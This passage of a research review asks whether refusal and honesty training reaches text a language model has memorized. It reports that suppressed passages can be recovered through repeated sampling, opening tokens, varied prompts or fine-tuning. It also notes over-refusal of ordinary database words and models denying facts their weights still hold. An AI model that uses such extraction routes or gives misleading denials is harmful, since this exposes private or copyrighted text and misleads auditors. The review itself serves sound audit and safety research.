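# Whether Safety Training Transfers to Text a Language Model Has Memorized

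## Memorized text, safety training and what transfer would mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and it stores some of that writing almost word for word, along with facts and skills that it can restate and apply. They then give it safety training so that it refuses harmful requests and answers honestly. This training changes how the model replies to people, but it is much less clear whether it also affects the stored passages, which can include private details and copyrighted books. Safety training might stop the model from outputting such text, remove it from the model entirely, or do neither.

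### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, a training algorithm runs the model on passages from the training data and adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine the model's output, and there are often billions of them. Training can reduce prediction error by learning a general pattern or by raising the probability of one specific paragraph, and the objective does not distinguish between the two. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

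Post-training is all the training that follows. It usually includes instruction tuning, which teaches the model to imitate example replies, and some form of preference training or reinforcement learning, which makes replies more probable if people or automated graders rate them highly. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies these methods as the usual source of refusal, and notes that behaviour learned this way may be sensitive to later updates or changes in prompting.

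Safety training is the part of post-training that sets limits on output. Refusal training rewards replies that decline harmful requests and, if well balanced, helpful replies to harmless ones. Honesty training rewards statements that fit the information the model has and admissions of uncertainty when that information is insufficient. Both score the model's replies, not the contents of its weights, so a model that has memorized an entire novel gets the same score as one that has memorized none of it if their replies during training are the same.

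### Memorized text and abstracted knowledge

*The Great Gatsby* can illustrate both memorized text and abstracted knowledge. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, the start of the passage that calls Tom and Daisy "careless people". The model continues with the book's exact words about one time in seven. The passage is memorized text, which means training data that the model gives a high enough probability to reproduce exactly or nearly exactly. A model may also hold the information that Tom and Daisy are married, which it can rephrase, use to answer a question about Daisy's husband, and combine with other facts about the plot. This is abstracted knowledge, which does not depend on any particular wording.

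The boundary between memorization and reasoning is gradual. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) places a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" between the two. The model has to retain the specific fact, as it would a memorized line, but can express it in sentences that never occurred in training.

In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) use "regurgitation" for any output that is a near-exact copy of training data, whatever the user intended, and "extraction" for cases where the user set out to obtain the copy. They treat memorization as a property of the model, which arises in training and exists whether or not anyone prompts the model in a way that reveals it. Their definition requires a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a specific piece of training data, so it excludes resemblance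 alone. They give the example of generated pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford. The character is recognizable, but no such picture existed to copy, and the model combined things it had learned separately.

### Why repetition and size increase memorization

A single training step changes a model's weights only slightly, but each time a passage recurs, its tokens become more probable, until the model can reproduce the whole passage. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured this in the GPT-Neo family, whose training data is public. The models rarely reproduced strings that occurred only a few times, and the share they could reproduce rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, between 2 and about 900 copies. The share of test sequences reproduced also rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold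 increase in model size.

Larger models are also better at guessing text they have never seen, which could explain such a result without any memorization. So Carlini and colleagues gave the same test to GPT-2, a family of similarly sized models trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly number series and stock phrases, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the gap has to come from GPT-Neo having trained on the text.

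Models usually need repeated exposure to a passage to memorize it verbatim. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, inserted new passages at controlled frequencies into the training of Pythia models, another open family. After a single exposure, a model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce on average only 12 tokens of a passage at the batch size nearest to realistic training. They also examined passages that the model seemed to have memorized from very few occurrences. Most were templates, slight variants of text that was common elsewhere, or predictable sequences. *Hubble* (2025) describes models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens with and without inserted text. They were built to establish "dilution", meaning that a passage repeated the same number of times is memorized less strongly in a larger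 corpus.

It is unsurprising that larger models can store more, but harder to explain why they also need fewer repetitions, since more storage space does not in itself make each training step more effective. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, isolated the effect by training models on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each, so that there was no language to understand. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at roughly 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. The models also memorized faster as training went on. When all the strings were replaced with new ones, the models learned the second set much sooner than the first, and the largest one-layer model stored some new strings after one presentation. Memorizing is in part a skill that a model acquires through practice, and larger models improve at it more. Storing strings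 after one presentation need not conflict with what Huang and colleagues saw after single exposures, because 100 random bits is short for a text, equivalent to about seven tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000.

### The standard test

Researchers usually measure memorization by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it produces the remaining 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 25 English words, long enough that a chance match is very unlikely for most prose. In the simplest version, the model always outputs the most probable next token (greedy decoding), and each passage either passes or fails.

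Discoverable memorization is text that a model completes correctly when given its true opening, which a tester can check only with a copy of the training data. Extractable memorization is text that someone can recover without that copy, so it is the better guide to what an outsider could obtain. The two categories can overlap almost completely for famous works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) recovered nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from Llama 3.1 70B using only the first few words of the first chapter, which any reader could supply. The paper also found that most of the 14 models tested had not memorized most of the 200 books sampled, so this case is an exception.

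The standard test misses some memorized text, for three separate reasons:

- **Short openings.** Carlini and colleagues found that their largest model completed 33% of test sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. They describe the remainder as "hidden" in the model until the prompt is long enough.
- **Greedy decoding.** Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give the case of a passage on which the greedy test fails because one correct token, the 37th of the continuation, is the model's second choice. With ordinary random sampling the same model outputs the full passage 16.2% of the time.
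- **Exact matching.** Cooper and colleagues (the 2026 study of near-verbatim extraction) found that 1.42% of Wikipedia sequences were extractable word for word from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 2.57% when they allowed a few changed, missing or added tokens.

The test also assumes that the model will continue the text it is given. A chatbot given 50 tokens of a novel may comment on them instead, and would then fail the test even if it had memorized the passage. A low score after post-training could therefore mean either that the model hasn't memorized the text or that it didn't continue the prompt.

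### Suppression and removal

The probability that a model outputs a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. If each of 50 tokens has probability 0.99, the model outputs the passage in 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of attempts. If each token has probability 0.95, it does so in about 8% of attempts. Hayes and colleagues extend this calculation to repeated attempts. If a passage appears with probability *p* in one attempt, it appears at least once in *n* independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

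| Probability of each token | Exact passage in one attempt | Average attempts needed | At least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 1.7 | nearly 100% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 | 99.97% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 | 40% |
| 0.50 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁵ | effectively zero |

Suppose post-training moves a passage from the first row to the second. The chance of extracting it in one attempt falls from 61% to 8%, which would look like a large success in an evaluation with one attempt per passage. But the passage is still almost certain to appear at least once in 100 attempts, and greedy decoding would produce it every time, because a token with probability 0.95 is always the most likely one.

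This is suppression, meaning that the text is less likely to appear but can still be recovered from the weights. Removal means that the weights have changed so that no known method will recover the text. For a given prompt, a natural benchmark for removal is a model that never trained on the passage. Such a model would normally be far less likely to produce a distinctive passage than even the last row of the table shows. Meeting that benchmark on one prompt would not be enough to show removal, because the drop in probability can be confined to a few tokens. If training cuts the first token's probability to 0.001 and leaves the other 49 at 0.99, the passage appears in about 6 attempts out of 10,000, but a user who types that first token gets the rest 61% of the time. This matters particularly for safety training because refusal appears to depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply.

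Cooper and Grimmelmann draw a comparison with Google Books, which keeps complete scans in its database but permanently withholds certain snippets and pages from its search results. They caution that the analogy is imperfect. One relevant difference is that the operator of a database can see exactly what it stores and delete a page, while nobody can list the contents of a model's weights in that way.

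Suppression also affects ordinary knowledge. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports an evaluation of 26 models on questions about culture, some of them sensitive. Models with alignment training refused the sensitive questions more often, but the answers they still gave were no worse, with an average accuracy score of 0.476 for base models and 0.658 for instruction-tuned ones. The study describes this as "gating rather than erasure". If safety training leaves ordinary knowledge in place behind a refusal, there is no obvious reason to expect it to delete memorized passages.

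### Three meanings of transfer

The claim that safety training "transfers" to memorized text can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the model withholds the text in ordinary use. When people ask for a song lyric, a chapter of a novel or something related, the model declines or summarizes. Evaluators can test this with realistic requests, but on a commercial product they have to account for filters. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a developer can block certain prompts or check outputs against a database of protected works. Such a filter may work well, but evaluators can't learn from it what training did to the model.

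A stronger claim is that the model withholds the text even under unusual prompts, such as the text's opening words with no request, a much longer context, a strange format, or the same prompt submitted many times. Repeated attempts matter because, as the table above shows, a model that withholds a passage from nearly everyone who asks once can still produce it for anyone who keeps asking.

The most demanding claim is that the model still does not reproduce the text after further training. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, can change the behaviour that post-training installed. If the model produces the passage after fine-tuning on unrelated material, the weights still contained it. The fine-tuning data must exclude the passage, because training on it could teach it to the model again. Passing this hard test does not prove that the text was removed, since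 someone may later find another way to recover it.

In each case, memorized text should also be compared with abstracted knowledge under the same prompts. If an unusual prompt elicits a harmful explanation in the model's own words as readily as it elicits a memorized page, the weakness is in refusal generally and has little to do with how the model stores text.

### Why transfer is uncertain

Transfer may plausibly fail for memorized text in particular, because refusal usually depends on what a request means, while a harmless-looking string of tokens can trigger recall. Safety training can teach a model to refuse an explicit request to recite a copyrighted chapter. But the chapter's opening line alone may trigger the recitation without resembling anything the model has learned to refuse. This is still a hypothesis, and the evidence for both parts of it is mixed.

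Most of the evidence about refusal comes from models that refuse too much. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that the cues behind mistaken refusals are close in meaning to the harmful examples used in training. Some are single words, such as "inject", "drop" and "execute", which are ordinary in database programming but can trigger a refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) also notes that safety-trained models often misjudge prompts that only seem toxic. Refusal thus seems to depend on how similar a request is, in wording and meaning, to previously refused requests. This fits the hypothesis reasonably well, because an excerpt from a novel or a web page would not normally resemble those requests.

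The other half concerns how a model stores and retrieves a passage. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) studied 442 paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M, a small base model, reproduces exactly. The researchers replaced the tokens in each paragraph's opening one at a time, and found that replacing any of a few distinctive tokens often disrupted recall the most. In one paragraph, changing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation began, reduced the number of continuation tokens that matched the original from 50 to 5. They also identified an attention head (a component that passes information between positions in the text) that focuses on rare words. They suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature to look it up. If so, the trigger for recall has little to do with whether a request is harmful.

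Huang and colleagues compared models that were nearly identical except that one had trained on the inserted passages, and swapped internal states between them. No single internal state encoded a whole passage. Some tokens depended on the opening, while others followed from grammar and the words just before. The model that had never seen the passages could predict about a quarter of the memorized tokens on its own. They conclude that a model partly reconstructs a memorized passage with its general language ability, and that many different inputs can start the process, including openings with some words replaced by similar ones. They then tested models that had supposedly unlearned certain passages. For two of the three methods tested, varying the prompts raised the share of fully recoverable passages from 22% to 56%. The trigger is therefore broader than an exact string, but whether meaning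 alone can retrieve memorized text is a separate question.

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) studied how a recitation starts separately from how it continues. They found points in Wikipedia passages where one more token of context determines whether GPT-Neo 125M recites or diverges, then traced the small sets of connections responsible. The connections that start a recitation can also continue it, but others can only continue it. The connections that block recitation worked across code, emails and web pages, while those that cause it were more specific to one kind of text. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis, since a general mechanism for blocking recitation seems possible, and post-training could in principle strengthen it.

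Merullo and colleagues provide further support for that possibility. They edited OLMo 2 7B by deleting components of certain weight matrices that matter little on average across the training data, reasoning that components used for only a few passages would be among them. They did not need to list the passages they wanted to suppress. Exact recall of a separate set of historical quotations fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Across their tests, the edited model kept 3–16% of its original performance at recitation, 74–86% at answering factual questions from memory, and 95–106% at logical reasoning. The edit clearly damaged memorized text more than abstracted knowledge, but it also impaired recall of facts, especially rare ones. Accuracy on which person runs which company fell by 78%, while accuracy on common facts barely changed, so an obscure fact may be stored in much the same way as a memorized sentence.

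The results suggest that memorized text is stored in many parts of a model. Nguyen and colleagues restored some recall of forgotten strings in a small model by putting back earlier weights from only the MLP layers, which process each position separately after attention has gathered information from the others. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarizes earlier research as showing that recall of full paragraphs has no single location and is entangled with general-purpose capabilities. If so, post-training that aims to preserve those capabilities would have limited ability to disrupt the memorized text, unless its objective specifically targeted recitation.

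Nearly all of these experiments used base models, most of them small. Stoehr and colleagues warn that instruction-tuned models "may behave and memorize entirely differently". The kind of post-training may also matter. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written safety reasoning, and preference optimization in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and found that the method changed how the model computes a refusal. A result for one safety-trained model may therefore not hold for another, even if both have memorized the same page.

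## Synthetic biographies that a model can recite but not use

Before asking whether refusal training reaches memorized text, it helps to know whether any later training does. Question answering is easier to study than refusal because each answer is right or wrong, and researchers can test the skill on facts left out of the question training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) built such a test in *Physics of Language Models* from biographies of 100,000 invented people.

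### Biographies first, questions second

Each person has a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the employer's city. The first five are drawn independently at random, so a person's university doesn't help predict their employer. A program writes one sentence per attribute, choosing from about 50 templates for each. In the basic dataset, everyone has a single biography, and the attributes always come in the same order, starting with the birth date. The name appears only once, at the beginning.

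Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small GPT-2-style model (124 million parameters) from scratch on these biographies alone, for 540 passes. By the end it had memorized them, and could predict the first token of each attribute from the preceding text with more than 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of the people, such as the birth city of a named person, and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model had been trained on everyone's biography, so answering these questions seemed to require only the memorized text and the skill it had just learned.

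The model answered almost perfectly for the people in the question training. For the others it averaged 9.7%, and more than half of that score came from birth dates, which it got right 33% of the time. A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes, had the same problem under every fine-tuning setting the researchers tried. The main cause is unlikely to be that fine-tuning damaged the model's memory of the biographies, because accuracy improved only slightly with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them.

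### What varied wording changes

Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies and kept the model and training settings the same. Some datasets gave each person several biographies with the same facts in different words, and some shuffled the sentences.

| Biographies used in pretraining | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One wording, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One wording, one random order per person | 4.4% |
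| One wording, five random orders per person | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, random orders | 96.6% |

Shuffling helped only when the model saw the same person's facts in several orders. With both kinds of variation, the model abstracted nearly all the facts from the text. *FictionalQA* (2025), which used invented events, likewise reports that the conditions that produce verbatim memorization may differ from those that favour learning facts.

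A model can sometimes use facts it has seen in only one wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, instead of adding them afterwards, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even with one fixed biography each. In another experiment, they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and trained the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect.

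The celebrity result limits what the 9.7% figure can show about commercial models. Web data describes many people in many different ways, and training on those descriptions may make facts about an obscure person usable even if they appear on only one page. But the benefit depended on the celebrities' biographies having a similar form to the others, so it may not extend to an unusual kind of document.

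### Where the model encodes a person's attributes

To find out why wording mattered, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal state. They fed biographies to the pretrained model and probed it at six points, each just before one of the attributes. At every point, they used the probes to predict all six attributes.

When the model had been trained on one fixed wording, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the token immediately before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. When the model had been trained on five wordings in random order, the probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly at the first position probed, before any of them had appeared in the text. A second type of probe used only the person's name, and its accuracy closely tracked the model's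 accuracy on questions.

The training objective accounts for the difference. In the fixed biographies, the model always predicts the employer after reading the name, birth date, birth city, university and field of study. It can learn to associate the employer with all of these details together, without associating it with the name alone. But a question contains only the name. When the order varies, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model then has to predict it from the name. This also explains the partial success with birth dates, which always come directly after the name in the fixed biographies.

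These models were small and trained only on biographies, and the invented facts lacked the connections that real facts have. Inventing the facts also ensured that no model could have learned the answers elsewhere. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results in follow-up work with a billion parameters and 20 million people, though the biographies were still synthetic.

A related pattern appears in models trained on real text. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) studied 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It took relations the models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, so that the answer for every European place became "crab". After fine-tuning on some of the places, a model could label the rest correctly only by using what it knew about continents. Across 70 relations,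 success correlated with how well a simple linear probe could read the original answer from the model before fine-tuning (r = 0.87 to 0.92 within each model). The correlation remained at 0.70 or higher after controlling for several other factors, including how well the model recalled the original facts. Although correlational, the result suggests that good recall does not guarantee that later training can build on a fact.

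### The reversal curse

Training on many paraphrases of a fact does not ensure that a model can recall it in both directions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. In one set, the description always came before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest model produced the right name 96.7% of the time when given a reworded description, but produced the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts trained with the name first, it produced the right description from the name 50.0% of the time and the right name from the description 0.0% of the time. In that reverse test, the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

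The model could answer new questions in the trained direction, so it had acquired some abstracted knowledge and was not just reciting. Narrow access is therefore not limited to memorized text. Berglund and colleagues suggest that when a model learns to predict B from A, the update changes how it represents A, but the objective does not reward a matching change to B.

Berglund and colleagues also found an asymmetry in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is less direct because the contents of GPT-4's training data are unknown. Safety training could also have contributed, since OpenAI may have trained the model not to reveal information about individuals. They therefore tested base models from the Llama 1 family, which had no such training, and these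 were also much better at naming the parent. An apparent refusal to disclose something can therefore be a failure of recall.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared facts learned through fine-tuning with the same facts supplied in the prompt. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the data from Berglund and colleagues in both ways. With the training documents in its prompt, the model answered reversed questions almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on them, it scored near zero on a multiple-choice test, worse than guessing, because it always chose names that had appeared as answers during training. The model could reverse a statement in its prompt, so the failure came from how fine-tuning had stored the fact.

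Fine-tuning can work better when the data includes rephrasings of the training documents and inferences from them. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write these, including reversals, and added them to the fine-tuning set. The fine-tuned model then scored about as well on reversed questions as a model given the documents in its prompt. Even without these additions, fine-tuning produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a large, connected body of knowledge about invented categories, perhaps because other facts supported the same conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that using one model and many made-up words limits the study.

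In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's success on reversals from near zero to 50% by changing its fine-tuning data. The curse is therefore not an absolute limit of models that predict text from left to right. But a model that passes a reversal test may store the two directions of a fact as separate entries rather than as one flexible representation. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found signs of this in models trained with other methods that reduce the problem.

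### Later tests of stored but inaccessible facts

A model might fail to answer because it learned the fact weakly, or because it never learned to retrieve facts in response to that kind of prompt. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separates these explanations using two copies of a 410-million-parameter model. In the first stage, one copy was trained on invented facts about capital cities written only as statements, while the other was trained on the same facts written as statements and in four other formats, including questions and dialogue. Both copies were then trained identically on 1,000 new facts, written only as statements.

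Both copies could complete the new statements more than 99% of the time. When the researchers presented the facts as list entries ending in a colon, a format neither copy had seen, the first copy scored 0% and the second 97.7%. Training the first copy on the new facts for four times as long did not help. The second copy's advantage came from a general retrieval skill, and the advantage remained substantial even when the first-stage facts were wrong. The skill worked poorly on prompts with a possessive, such as "X's capital is", where accuracy was only 16.5%.

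Jang and colleagues also showed that the first copy had stored the facts it could not retrieve. When they replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state from an ordinary statement, accuracy on the list format rose from 0% to 96.3%. In a related experiment with several kinds of fact, changing only the end of the prompt from a colon to "is" raised accuracy on capitals from 0.2% to 81.4%. A model may therefore seem to lack a set of facts under one prompt but recall most of them when a single word of the prompt changes.

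Combining facts is harder still. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on biomedical and academic facts that were new to them. The models recalled individual facts at least 97% of the time, but answered only 5–18% of questions that required chaining two of them. Copying the model's internal representation of an entity from one layer to another raised those scores by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. That is an upper bound, because the researchers chose the most effective layers after seeing the results. The models did much better (77–98%) when they only had to find what two facts had in common, so whether a model can use a fact depends on the task as well as on the fact.

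Much larger models have a related problem with real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original article up to where the fact appears, or after reading the same text with a question at the end. It counted a fact as known only if the model correctly answered four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34%. Letting the models reason before answering reduced this to 11–12%.

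Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because one success was enough to count a fact as stored, while a single failed question counted against recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited, but could directly recall 63.3% and 84.6% of those stored facts. Rephrasing a question made no detectable difference in any model, so the small models' extreme sensitivity to wording doesn't seem to carry over to well-documented facts in large ones. However, Wikipedia facts often appear elsewhere in other words, so the study does not show what happens to a document that exists in only one version.

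There is also evidence that later training can make facts learned by rote usable. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on invented pairs of names joined by a meaningless token. They then fine-tuned it for one pass on 50 of the 100 pairs for each relation, using a meaningful prompt such as a question about someone's mother. Accuracy across new phrasings rose from 36% to 76%, and the model could also retrieve pairs left out of fine-tuning. In some settings a single example was enough.

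This seems to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, but a difference between the two kinds of training text may explain why. In the pairs, the answer follows the name almost directly, much as the birth date does in the biographies. The model had to link the two during memorization, and later training only had to give the link a meaning. If that explanation is right, the words the model learned to use as the cue matter more than whether it learned the fact by rote.

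### What follows for refusal and honesty

None of these experiments on stored facts trained a model to refuse. The nearest evidence comes from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), in which a Llama model was trained to refuse instead of giving one type of false answer, those with no real link to its stored knowledge of the subject. It then refused 82% of new cases of that type, but only 28% of cases in which the false answer drew on genuine associations. The study attributes this gap to differences in the model's internal states. But it concerned factual errors, so it does not show how refusal would apply to a memorized passage.

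The question-answering results support only an inference about refusal, and there is a good reason to doubt it. A model has to retrieve a person's employer to answer a question about it, but it only has to recognize the kind of question to refuse. If it were trained to decline such questions about half of the people, it might decline them for everyone, including people whose details it could not retrieve, so refusal could generalize well in the same setting where question answering failed.

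After fine-tuning, the model could plausibly still recite a fixed biography if given its first four sentences, because LoRA had only a small effect. This prompt contains no question and closely matches the context in which the model learned to predict the employer. The biography experiments scored answers to questions and did not test continuation after fine-tuning. If the model can still recite the text, the employer would be easy to obtain through continuation but nearly unavailable in conversation.

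This limitation gives people some privacy, because a stranger who asks about a person would usually learn nothing, and those able to prompt a continuation would mostly already have part of the document. It also makes the model harder to audit. An auditor who only asked questions would conclude that the model did not know where most of the held-out people worked, although it had memorized the sentence that gives each employer. An auditor who asked questions in only one direction could make the same mistake about abstracted knowledge.

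Honesty training has a similar problem. A common way to teach a model to admit ignorance is to find questions it answers wrongly and reward it for saying it does not know. Doing this with the fixed biographies would teach the model to deny knowing details it could still recite. The reply would be accurate in that the model cannot answer the question, but misleading because its weights still contain the information.

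A model's inability to use what it has memorized may not last either. Wu and colleagues had a model memorize 100 harmless facts of the form "A is the mother of B", then fine-tuned it on 50 of the pairs with the claim that A was abusing B. The model extended the accusation to the other 50 pairs and still answered questions about the original facts correctly. The pairs were invented and each answer appeared right next to the name, so the result may not hold for longer documents. But the experiment shows that a small amount of later training can make a model use memorized associations harmfully without any sign of this in its ordinary answers.

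Researchers could also use the biographies to test refusal directly. They could train a model to refuse questions about half of the people, then test it on the other half by asking questions and by prompting it to continue the biographies, some with fixed wording and some with varied wording. If the model refused the questions but not the continuations, and the gap were wider for the fixed biographies, that would be evidence of a weakness specific to memorized text and not just of weak refusal.

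## How much ordinary and targeted post-training reduces copying

Post-training can make a language model copy much less of its pretraining data, even when none of the training targets copying. *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) compares Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B with two versions of it trained using Tulu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe. One version had only the instruction tuning, while the other also had the preference training and reinforcement learning that follow it.

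### Before and after ordinary post-training

Chen and colleagues measured unwanted copying in three ways. For web pages, they gave the model 64 tokens of a page and compared its next 32 tokens with the original. For books, they gave it 200 tokens and compared the next 50. They counted the output as a copy if it contained more than half of the original's tokens in the same order, with gaps allowed. This is much looser than the standard exact-match test, so the scores include some text that a model could partly guess. For creative writing, they asked for stories, poems and speeches without supplying source text. They measured the share of 11-grams in the output (sequences of 11 consecutive words or word pieces) that also occur in the Pile, a large public collection of training text.

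A fourth test covered copying that the user wants. The researchers gave a title and author and asked for either a poem or the opening of a public-domain book.

| Model | Web pages | Books | Creative writing | Requested quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 33.4% | 16.0% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| After instruction tuning | 22.1% | 1.8% | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| After all of Tulu 3 | 19.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 28.0% |

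Instruction tuning produced nearly all of the drop in copying from books, while later training stages produced most of the drop in creative writing. Training did not reduce copying by damaging the model, since the model's average score on knowledge and reasoning rose from 61.8 to 73.9.

Some of the drop in copying for web pages and books may have happened only because the post-trained model was less likely to continue a fragment of text. That cannot explain why the model also produced less text matching the Pile in creative writing, where the prompts contained no fragment to continue.

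But the model recited requested passages about as often after post-training as before, so ordinary post-training seems to have reduced unrequested copying while leaving at least some of the memorized text in the model. The comparison is imperfect because the requested quotations came from different works. Even so, these scores support only the weakest kind of transfer, in which a model copies less in ordinary use.

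### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

Chen and colleagues also designed a form of post-training that does target copying, called Paraphrase Preference Optimization, or ParaPO. It has three steps:

1. **Find memorized segments.** The researchers took a million random documents from a web-crawl portion of the Pile, gave the model the first 64 tokens of each and compared its next 32 with the original. They kept the 16,000 segments that it reproduced most closely.
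2. **Paraphrase them.** A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, rewrote each segment in different words with the same meaning.
3. **Train on the pairs.** The researchers then used direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training, to make each paraphrase more probable relative to its original.

For an original segment *x* and its paraphrase *y*, the training minimizes this loss:

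ℓ(x, y) = −log σ( β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] − β log [π(x) / π₀(x)] )

π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole paraphrase, and π₀(y) is the probability from a frozen copy made before training began. The two terms with *x* are the same probabilities for the original. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in probability.

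At the start the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1, and that training makes the paraphrase twice as likely and the original a hundred times less likely. The loss then falls to about 0.46, mostly because of the drop in the original's probability. Making just one token of the original a hundred times less likely would be enough to produce that drop, so the objective rewards this as much as a change spread across the whole passage.

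The table compares ParaPO with several alternatives, all applied to the base model. The paper gives that model's book score as 15.6% here but 16.0% in the earlier comparison.

| Training added to Llama 3.1 8B | Web pages | Books | Creative writing | Requested quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 15.6% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| Unlearning the test books (gradient ascent) | 28.2% | 0.4% | 16.9% | 17.0% |
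| Unlearning the test books (negative preference optimization) | 28.3% | 0.0% | 17.7% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary training on the paraphrases | 31.9% | 11.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| ParaPO with random segments | 24.4% | 12.6% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| ParaPO | 21.6% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.5% |

The ParaPO pairs contained memorized text from web pages and none of the test passages, yet training on them reduced copying from books by about 90%. This fits the earlier finding by Lasy and colleagues that the connections that block recitation in a small model work across several kinds of text.

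The two unlearning methods had the opposite pattern. They used the test books as their forget set and almost eliminated copying from them, but barely changed how much the model copied in creative writing. They mainly taught the model not to reproduce particular books, and it still copied from other sources without being asked.

ParaPO's effect depended on training the model against the original wording and on using passages it had memorized. Ordinary training on the paraphrases did little, and the version with random segments reduced copying from books much less than ParaPO did. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model has difficulty telling a passage from its paraphrase unless it has memorized one of them. In 10,000 documents left out of training, they also found that ParaPO lowered the probability most for text the model had previously predicted with high probability. Some of that text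 may have been boilerplate that any good model could predict.

The main drawback of ParaPO was that the base model became much worse at quoting on request, correctly reciting 1.5% of requested passages, down from 26.5%. The training pairs contain no user requests, so they don't teach the model to treat a poem someone asked for differently from a paragraph copied into a story unasked. Knowledge that doesn't depend on exact wording declined much less. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 64.0 to 61.2, though the mathematics score also fell, from 58.0 to 53.5.

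The effect was similar but smaller in Qwen2.5 7B, a base model from Alibaba. Copying in creative writing fell from 15.1% to 10.2% and quotation on request fell from 31.0% to 12.5%, while the knowledge score dropped by about one point. In both models, this kind of training affected memorized text far more than general knowledge. Chen and colleagues tested no models larger than 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorize more.

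### Switching copying on and off

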